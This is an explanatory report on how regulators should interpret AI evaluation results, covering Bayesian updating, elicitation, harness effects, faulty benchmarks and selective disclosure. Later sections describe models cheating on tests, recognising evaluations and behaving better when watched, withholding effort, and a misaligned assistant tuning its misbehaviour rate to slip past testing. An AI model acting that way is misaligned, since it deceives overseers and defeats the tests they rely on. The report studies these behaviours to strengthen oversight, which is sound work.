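# How regulators should update beliefs from ambiguous, strategically shaped AI evaluation results

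## What an evaluation report is and how a regulator learns from it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, with a rule for scoring the outcome. An evaluator might ask a language model several hundred questions about handling pathogens and count the correct answers, or place the model in a simulated computer network and record whether it breaks into the machines. The companies that build the most capable systems run such tests before they release a model and publish the results in model reports or system cards. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), regulators have begun to treat these tests as their main empirical basis for oversight.

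Nobody can see that an AI system is dangerous just by looking at it, so a regulator has to infer whether it is from the evaluation report. The regulator has a score and a description of how it was obtained, and knows that whoever obtained it usually hopes for a particular decision. From these, the regulator has to judge how far the score should change their opinion, and in which direction.

### From test to decision

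Evaluators produce a score in a fairly settled order. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Under the guide, the evaluator first writes down why the test exists and which ability it should measure. The evaluator then chooses tasks, often from a public benchmark, which is a standard set of test items. The next step is to set a protocol that specifies which items to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. This stage includes elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. After that, the evaluator writes the code, runs the test and looks for bugs.

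The Network warns that weak elicitation can lead to a serious misjudgment, because a model may have abilities that do not appear under default settings. The regulator's difficulty starts with interpreting the results, which the Network's guide leaves out of scope.

Every step of an evaluation leaves room for choices that can change the harm rate even when the model stays the same. Kaur points out that the rate depends on the model and also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the account of who might do what harm) and how the evaluator samples the items.

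The developer mostly chooses. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outsiders have typically tested a saved version of the model through a software interface before release, without seeing the company's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal arrangement to date.

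*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. A report that meets it gives the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the score. It also states which results would have been evidence that the model has the dangerous ability and which would have been evidence that it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues write that many published reports omit basic details of method. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds an item that matters to a regulator: the decision the result will inform and the outcome that would trigger each action.

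An evaluation report should reach someone with the power to act on it, but in Britain nobody quite has that power. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment differs from the company's. A regulator that reads a report, holds a probability and applies fixed thresholds to it is therefore a simplification, but a useful one because it isolates what the report alone can justify.

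### Bayes' rule, with an example

A regulator might start with a prior of 20% that a new system is dangerous, meaning the probability it assigns before any test. An honest test is available, which the developer runs as described and reports whatever the result. The test is passed by 90% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones. The regulator allows limited release, say to vetted customers, when the probability of danger is 30% or below, and general release when it is 10% or below. At 20%, it would allow only limited release.

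Imagine 1,000 systems for which the same figures hold.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Safe | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| All | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 systems that pass, 60 (7.7%) are dangerous, compared with 140 (63.6%) of the 220 that fail. These percentages are the regulator's posteriors, its probabilities that a system is dangerous after seeing the result. The regulator can allow general release after a pass, but not even limited release after a fail.

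Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the table, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. This is 0.3 / 0.9, or 1/3, for a pass and 0.7 / 0.1, or 7, for a fail. The prior odds that the system is dangerous are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1 to 12 after a pass, a probability of 7.7%, and 7 to 4 after a fail, a probability of 63.6%.

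The odds form separates the regulator's prior from the test's likelihood ratio, so regulators who disagree about a system can still agree on what a test showed. A more worried regulator that began at 50%, for example, would apply the same ratio of 1/3 to a pass, arrive at 25%, and allow limited release only.

Kaur derives a release rule by weighing the harm of releasing a dangerous system against the harm of needlessly holding back a safe one. The threshold for general release is a 10% probability of danger, or odds of 1 to 9, which suits a regulator that considers the wrongful release nine times as bad as the needless delay. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, the regulator needs a result with a likelihood ratio of 4/9 or less to allow general release. A pass has a ratio of 1/3, which is low enough, but not by much. If 45% of dangerous systems passed instead of 30%, the ratio would be 1/2 and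 the posterior 11.1%, which is too high for general release.

Much therefore depends on the 30%, and someone has to measure it. The direct way is to run the test on models that have the dangerous ability, as one would check a medical test on patients who have the disease. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and notes that laboratories routinely build them, yet almost none report how often their procedure detects one. The corresponding figure for safe systems is even harder to establish, because it requires models that really are acceptable. Without both figures, a regulator can't determine how much a pass should change its beliefs. If nearly every system passes a test, whether safe or dangerous, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the regulator learns almost nothing from it, however demanding the questions look.

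### Why the average posterior equals the prior

Before the result arrives, the regulator can already work out what it will believe in each case and how often each case will occur. It expects a pass 78% of the time and a fail 22% of the time, so its average posterior is

0.78 × 7.7% + 0.22 × 63.6% = 20%

which is the prior again. The table shows why. The test sorts the systems into two groups and makes none of them safer or more dangerous. There were 200 dangerous systems at the start, and there are still 200 afterwards, 60 in one group and 140 in the other.

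Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, call this the martingale property of beliefs, after the mathematical term for a fair game. If the regulator could foresee that its estimate would fall to 12% whatever the report contained, it would already have reason to believe 12% and should not hold 20% today.

The rule allows large movements as long as they balance on average. In the example, a likely small fall (78% of the time, by 12.3 percentage points) offsets an unlikely large rise (22% of the time, by 43.6 points). LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes this pattern in general terms.

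The rule also does not protect the regulator from being misled by a single result. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* illustrates this with a die that may be loaded towards five. Even the loaded die lands on another number 80% of the time, and each time it does, a careful observer becomes slightly more confident that it is fair. Likewise, 30% of dangerous systems pass the honest test, and the regulator then gives them only a 7.7% probability of being dangerous. Averaged over passes and fails, though, that probability is 46.9% for a dangerous system and 13.3% for a safe one, so the average moves in the right direction in both cases.

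If the developer has a different prior and puts the probability of danger at 5%, it expects a pass 87% of the time and expects the regulator's estimate to average 15.0% after the test. This illustrates the theorem in Kartik and colleagues' title, that each party expects good information to bring the other closer to its own view. A confident developer can therefore have honest reasons to want an honest test, and its eagerness to be tested doesn't prove that it is trying to trick the regulator.

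The regulator can also use the balance to check its own reasoning. If it could never have received a fail, it was certain to receive a pass whether the system was dangerous or safe. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the estimate has to stay at 20%, and a regulator that is reassured by the pass has used the wrong ratio.

### Noise, ambiguity and shaping

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows the pass rates and that the developer did what it described. Real reports depart from these assumptions in different ways, which require different remedies.

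Noise is chance error at known rates. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, tried to get four AI platforms to help plan an attack, and all four did. MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) that the office acknowledged it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its tests did not support comparisons among the platforms. More trials reduce this kind of error. In the running example, suppose the regulator asks for ten independent runs and requires at least seven passes. A dangerous system then passes about 1% of the time instead of 30%, and a safe one fails about 1% of the time instead of 10%.

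The rarer the bad behaviour, the more trials a regulator needs. Kaur works through an example in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. If a dangerous system gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 and a safe one to one in 200, this clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, and the regulator's probability that the system is dangerous drops from 20% to 1.8%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability drops only to about 16%. Bringing the ratio down to 0.1 takes 458 prompts in the first case and 4,602 in the second. The prompts must also be independent. Test authors often write many variants of one template, and with 25 variants per template and even a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, a sample provides only as much information as an independent sample about 29% of its size. Still, a larger testing budget can address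 these problems. Baley and Veldkamp explain in *Bayesian learning* that when each observation is unbiased and its error distribution is known, uncertainty shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate.

A result is ambiguous when its link to the truth is unknown, so that several likelihood ratios are possible. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the evaluators made only a weak attempt to draw it out, or that safeguards blocked the answers. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers often can't tell from a report which explanation is right. If a weak attempt in the running example lets 90% of dangerous systems pass, the same share as safe ones, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1. The estimate then stays at 20%, and the regulator should stop at limited release. With proper elicitation, the same pass would have lowered the estimate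 to 7.7% and supported general release.

Ten runs with the same elicitation do not settle whether the system is dangerous. After ten passes, the probability of danger is about four in a million if the elicitation was good and still 20% if it was feeble, so the two estimates are further apart than after one pass. A regulator who considers good and feeble elicitation equally likely, whether the system is safe or dangerous, would put the probability at 14.3% after one pass, and no number of further passes could bring it below 11.1%. The regulator could not approve general release until somebody found out how the evaluators had done the elicitation.

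The choice of prompts raises the same difficulty. Kaur shows that a clean result on test prompts places no upper limit on harm in actual use unless one assumes some connection between the test prompts and users' requests. Testing a hundred thousand more prompts from the same pool does not remove the need for that assumption.

Shaping is any choice by the developer that changes which results the regulator sees or how good they look. It can be honest, as when a company leaves out a failed first attempt because it sincerely believes the set-up was faulty. It can also be fraudulent. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Repeating the manipulated tests would only have measured the false figure more precisely.

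Extra runs can make a pass less informative when the developer chooses which results to submit. Suppose the developer runs the regulator's test five times and submits a single pass. A dangerous system will pass at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, and a safe one almost always will, so the likelihood ratio of that pass is 0.83. The regulator's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous should then fall only from 20% to 17.2%, and with more attempts it would fall less. A regulator that knew about the five attempts could use 0.83 instead of the single-run ratio of 1/3. Usually it does not know how many attempts there were, so shaping also makes the result ambiguous. Unlike in ordinary cases of ambiguity, someone with a stake in the decision chose what to leave out.

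## Why one result can support several readings

A result can have several readings even when the developer reports everything and means well, because careful people make different choices about how to test. For a regulator, the direction of the resulting error matters as much as its size. A system looks safer than it is when it scores too low on a test of a dangerous ability or too high on a test of good behaviour.

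### What counts as a success

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts.

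| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the attempts as failures makes the model look too weak if it could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out avoids both errors but removes all the data on several of the long tasks that reveal the most about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

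Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon longer than a 40-hour working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first rule but not under the other two. More attempts would narrow the intervals, but the regulator would still not know which row to use.

METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research, and that it fell short of the level OpenAI calls "Critical" for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. In Bayesian terms, the time-horizon test moved METR's estimate very little, and METR relied on its prior and on the developer's evidence.

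The human times behind the measure are also uncertain. METR averages the times of only the people who completed a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with failed human attempts included, which raised them by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend is more robust than any single horizon value.

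Even an accurate time horizon is easy to misread. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the systems. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that the horizons also overstate what systems can do in real, messier work. If he is right, a regulator who takes the figures literally will overestimate how capable, and so how dangerous, the systems are.

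There is also no agreed figure for how often a model cheats. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan put the rate at 4.1%. A third group, whose benchmark is still in development, found about 30%, according to peralice (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

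The three groups used different tests, so all three figures may be correct. A regulator with a limit of 10% would approve the model on Gray Swan's test and reject it on the other two. How models compare with each other varies less between tests. CheatBench and Gray Swan both put Opus 5.5 near the honest end and models from the Grok and Gemini families near the dishonest end. Results also depend on how the instructions are worded. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep the tendency in check.

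### The software around the model

A language model only produces text, so to play a game or repair a program it needs a harness, the software that passes it the task, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier exchange it can still see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features.

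Those two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Two settings lower, they were 54.8% and 99.9%. Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and, in longer games, its oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its products use them. ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike,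 and it now publishes both scores with labels.

Each side is right about a different question. A regulator assessing what the public could do with a system needs results from the set-up the public will have, and the standard harness understates that capability. Measuring how far a new model has moved beyond an old one requires the same harness for both. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

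OpenAI had a commercial reason to find out why its model did badly at puzzles. A model's low score on a test of its ability to help with pathogens would suit its developer, who would have less reason to look for two settings that triple the score.

### Faulty test items

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model has to add a feature, and hidden tests then check its code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended the benchmark in February 2026, after OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it had audited in the predecessor, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are also broken.

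The audit began with an automated filter that checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. OpenAI then reviewed the suspect tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five experienced software engineers also examined each suspect task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

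The faults push scores in both directions. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions omit a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour, so correct work fails and a model looks too weak. Other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes, which makes a model look too strong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied the solutions from the projects' histories.

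The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with this score must have passed at least 105 broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. If it passed all 249 broken tasks, it solved only 338 of the sound ones, or 70%. The overall score is therefore consistent with any success rate from 70% to 100% on the sound tasks.

The audit may be biased toward finding tests that are too strict, because OpenAI's filter examined records of failed attempts, which reveal such tests much better than they reveal lenient ones. The two reviews also disagreed most about lenient tests. The engineers named these as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

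### What reports leave out

When a test is described in full, readers can at least learn about its harness and any faulty items, but reports on dangerous abilities often omit details. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests. They chose reports among the most detailed then available: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts completed the checklist separately, and then all three authors settled disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

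Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison in part or in full, but any single test met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best-documented test in the Opus report met 11 of 23. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and none specified what result would have overturned its conclusion. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison describes their reporting habits and does not show that they broke a rule.

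Some of the omissions made a system look safer. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and it did somewhat better than they did. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

The o3 report did not show that the model had improved on its predecessor, o1, in practical virology knowledge. Both scored 59% on a test that required picking one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after the o3 report appeared, so a reader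 could not reasonably accuse OpenAI of hiding anything.

The Opus 4 report gives the result of a private 33-question test on biological weapons but does not show what kind of questions it used, so readers cannot tell how worrying the result is. A high score would mean little if the questions tested simple facts, but it would be alarming if they required planning. Companies have a fair reason to keep such questions private, but Reed and colleagues point out that one example, edited if necessary, would help a great deal.

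The most serious gap is between the score and the conclusion. OpenAI's o3 report placed its models on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, while Google DeepMind's report concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the dangerous level. Yet both models did well on tests of biological knowledge. A strong score is, on its face, evidence of danger, so a reader needs an argument to treat it as compatible with safety. There may be a good one, such as that answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. If so, the company should give it and state what score would have changed its conclusion. If no score would have, the system could not fail the test, and the result should not change the regulator's estimate.

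Outside evaluators can run into the same problem. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI systems speed up Anthropic's research. It concluded that abilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier pace, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that the published version lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, and adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A regulator with only the public version could not check METR's judgment or tell whether the missing material would make the situation look better or worse.

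### Systems that may recognise a test

Every case so far assumes that a system behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. That assumption is weaker if the system can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The concern applies if the system's behaviour changes when a situation looks like a test, whether or not the system is conscious or wants anything.

Suppose a quarter of the dangerous systems in the running example recognise the test and behave as well as safe ones. The share of dangerous systems that pass then rises from 30% to 45%, which is enough to rule out general release after a pass. As the share of dangerous systems that recognise the test grows, the likelihood ratio of a pass gets closer to 1.

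Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use a simple game to show how much depends on this. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and releases it only if every piece of code is secure. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would prefer to write insecure code once released. An aligned assistant always passes. The table shows how much 1,000 clean tests should change that probability under three assumptions. The last column starts from this report's usual 20% instead of 50%.

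| A misaligned assistant ... | Chance that it passes | Probability of misalignment after a pass, from 50% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| misbehaves in a fixed 1% of cases | 0.004% | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 93,000 |
| chooses how often to misbehave, but can't tell tests from use | 37% | 27% | 8.4% |
| can always tell tests from use | 100% | 50% | 20% |

The more often the assistant in the second row misbehaves, the more it gains if the company releases it, but the more likely the company is to catch it first. If it gains nothing from writing secure code, its best rate of misbehavior is about one case in 1,000. At that rate, the tests catch it 63% of the time. If they miss it, customers receive about ten pieces of insecure code.

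With 10,000 tests, the best rate falls to about one in 10,000, and the expected damage falls to a single piece. The chance of passing remains 37%, because the assistant lowers its rate as the number of tests grows. Extra testing therefore limits the harm a misaligned assistant does, but it doesn't make a pass stronger evidence that the assistant is aligned.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this result, which fails if the assistant can do harm that the company does not notice, or if it can sometimes be certain that it is in real use. More tests can help if the clues that reveal which setting the assistant is in occur mainly in tests, but if they occur only in real use, a misaligned assistant may pass every test, however many there are. A regulator who sees only the 1,000 clean results cannot tell which case applies.

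The game shows what could happen, and researchers have begun to measure what happens in practice. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a system behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they would be graded or overseen as their training went on. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found awareness of being tested in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

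One small experiment suggests that a system can look better behaved than it is when it knows it is being tested. peralice placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts it to cheat, then added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of attempts in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison uses only one environment.

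A larger study at OpenAI found the reverse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

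Success seems to have depended mainly on what a model guessed the test was about. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it concerned warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the test cases matched real ones only approximately, and OpenAI benefits from a finding that its models behave better in use. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a regulator can't correct for evaluation awareness by marking down every good result by a fixed amount.

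To correct a result for evaluation awareness, a regulator would need to know the direction and size of its effect on the system being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives neither. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It did not report whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. If 95% of the transcripts showed good behaviour, for example, the rate without any awareness could in principle be as low as 52% or as high as 100%. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring how common the awareness is, which many developers could not do, and for admitting that it lowers the company's confidence.

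OpenAI's main answer is to make tests more like real use. In a simulated deployment, the new model responds to conversations that users had with an earlier model. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that models in these simulations showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in actual use. The method also predicted the rate of misbehaviour after release better than the alternatives, at least for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by half or more. But Infobae reports that OpenAI warns a model may still detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses of its tools. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that the company recommends combining fixed tests, monitoring of real use and deliberate searches for failures, since no single method is as convincing alone.

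Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a system may hold back effort. An honest good performance shows that the system has at least that much ability, but a poor one doesn't rule out greater ability. The results that most often support a release are low scores on dangerous abilities. Withheld effort could make these scores misleading, and the error would always make the system look safer than it is.

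METR has argued that evaluators can sometimes rule out deliberate underperformance. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote down during its tests, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing this. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances also increased METR's confidence. This evidence is stronger than a score alone, but it depends on the written reasoning being a fair record and on OpenAI's answers being true.

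Written reasoning is getting harder to interpret. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI's own report on the model gives two possible explanations. The model may recognise tests less often, which would make its good behaviour in them stronger evidence of how it behaves outside them. Or it may recognise tests without saying so, which would weaken that evidence.

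METR drew a favourable conclusion from the same model's open cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report these, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. The observations make it more likely that the model misbehaves and also more likely that its developer would notice. METR accepts the implication that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. METR writes that to find out whether it had, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

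## Selective reporting and what silence means

A developer can fully describe every test in its report and still leave out the tests that went badly. The regulator then has to decide what to infer when a report doesn't mention, say, a test of whether the system can break into computer networks. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, starting with an argument that hiding a bad result shouldn't work.

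### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may end up revealing it even when it is poor. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose every developer runs a safety test with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest. A developer can report its score to the regulator or stay silent, but it can't lie. It wants the regulator's estimate of its score to be as high as possible.

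If every developer stayed silent, the regulator's best estimate of each system's score would be the average, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would then do better by disclosing. The regulator could infer that the developers still silent have scores between 0 and 50, so it would lower its estimate for them to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 would then do better by disclosing too, and the estimate would fall to 12.5. This continues until the regulator treats silence as a score of 0, and only a developer with a score of 0 gains nothing by disclosing.

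Vague statements unravel in the same way. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) gives the example of a claim that a student is in the top ten. A rational reader should conclude that the student came tenth, since anyone who came ninth would have reason to say so. Likewise, if a developer reports only that its model answered fewer than half the questions about pathogens, the regulator should assume it answered just under half.

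This often doesn't work, so a regulator can't count on learning everything from voluntary disclosure. Hagenbach and Saucet cite several studies of real markets in which sellers disclosed only part of what they knew, including one on how business schools publicise their rankings.

### How well the premises fit AI evaluation

The argument works only if the regulator knows that a result exists. AI regulators often don't know this, because so much testing happens inside the companies. If a report includes no network-attack test, the company may never have run one.

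The developer must also be able to prove its score and unable to fake one. If developers could make up scores, they would all claim 100, and the regulator would learn nothing from claims or from silence. Economists usually justify this assumption by pointing to heavy penalties for false reports. A regulator with access to the model could rerun a test, but only with the developer's prompts and tools. The gaps that Reed and colleagues found in published reports suggest that the regulator usually would not have them.

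For silence to imply a bad result, disclosure must also be harmless. Publishing questions about biological weapons might help an attacker, and a full account of elicitation methods might help a competitor, so an honest company can have good reasons to withhold a result. A confidential report to the regulator would avoid most of these risks.

The regulator must know whether the developer wants to raise or lower the regulator's estimate. This is clear enough for a test of whether a system refuses harmful requests, but less clear for tests of ability, because a high score in programming or biology attracts customers and can also be a sign of danger. A company that says nothing about such a test might be hiding a weak result from its customers or a strong one from the regulator, so "assume the worst" could mean assuming either a low score or a high one.

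The argument assumes that each developer has one result to show or hide, and that the regulator is as suspicious of silence as it should be. But developers can often retry a test, and experiments have found that many people are not suspicious enough.

### When there may be no result to show

Ronald Dye amended the argument in 1985 by allowing for a developer that has no result. Such a developer can't prove that it has none, so a developer with a bad result can pretend to have none too. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) uses this set-up and derives the cutoff score below which a developer stays silent. A score at the cutoff equals the regulator's estimate after silence.

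Take the same evenly spread scores, and suppose that a result exists half the time, for reasons unrelated to how safe the system is. Of 1,000 developers, 500 have no result, and the regulator's best estimate for them is 50. Of the other 500, 207 have scores below 41.4, and these average 20.7. If they stay silent too, the average for all 707 silent developers is

(500 × 50 + 207 × 20.7) / 707 = 41.4

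A developer with a score of 41.4 therefore gets the same estimate whether it discloses or not. Developers with higher scores disclose, and those with lower scores stay silent. If *q* is the chance that no result exists, the cutoff is 100√*q* / (1 + √*q*).

| Chance that a result exists | Developers withhold scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
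| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

A duty to test can therefore increase disclosure even if publication remains voluntary, because it makes the innocent explanation for silence less likely. In the last row, 99% of developers have a result, but those with the worst 9% of scores still hide them, and these are the scores the regulator most needs to see. To get them, the regulator has to be certain that the test took place, for instance because developers must register each test before running it.

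A duty to publish without a duty to test could discourage testing. Suppose a developer shares the regulator's prior and must publish whatever it finds. It can expect a test to leave the regulator's estimate unchanged on average, since the average posterior equals the prior. If the test costs money, or if someone could later use a bad result in court, the developer may prefer not to run it.

In the running example, suppose half of all systems are tested, and developers submit passes and hide fails. Developers are then silent about 85% of dangerous systems (50% untested and 35% failed) and 55% of safe ones (50% untested and 5% failed). Silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.55, which raises the probability of danger from 20% to 27.9%. If 90% of systems are tested, the ratio is 3.84 and the probability rises to 49.0%. The regulator could allow limited release after silence in the first case but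 not in the second.

Laboratory experiments support the general pattern. Hagenbach and Saucet report that King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) found that unravelling fails more often when the sender is less likely to have any information.

### How people respond to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are suspicious enough of missing information. In their game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act on what they knew or could infer. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they had repeated feedback.

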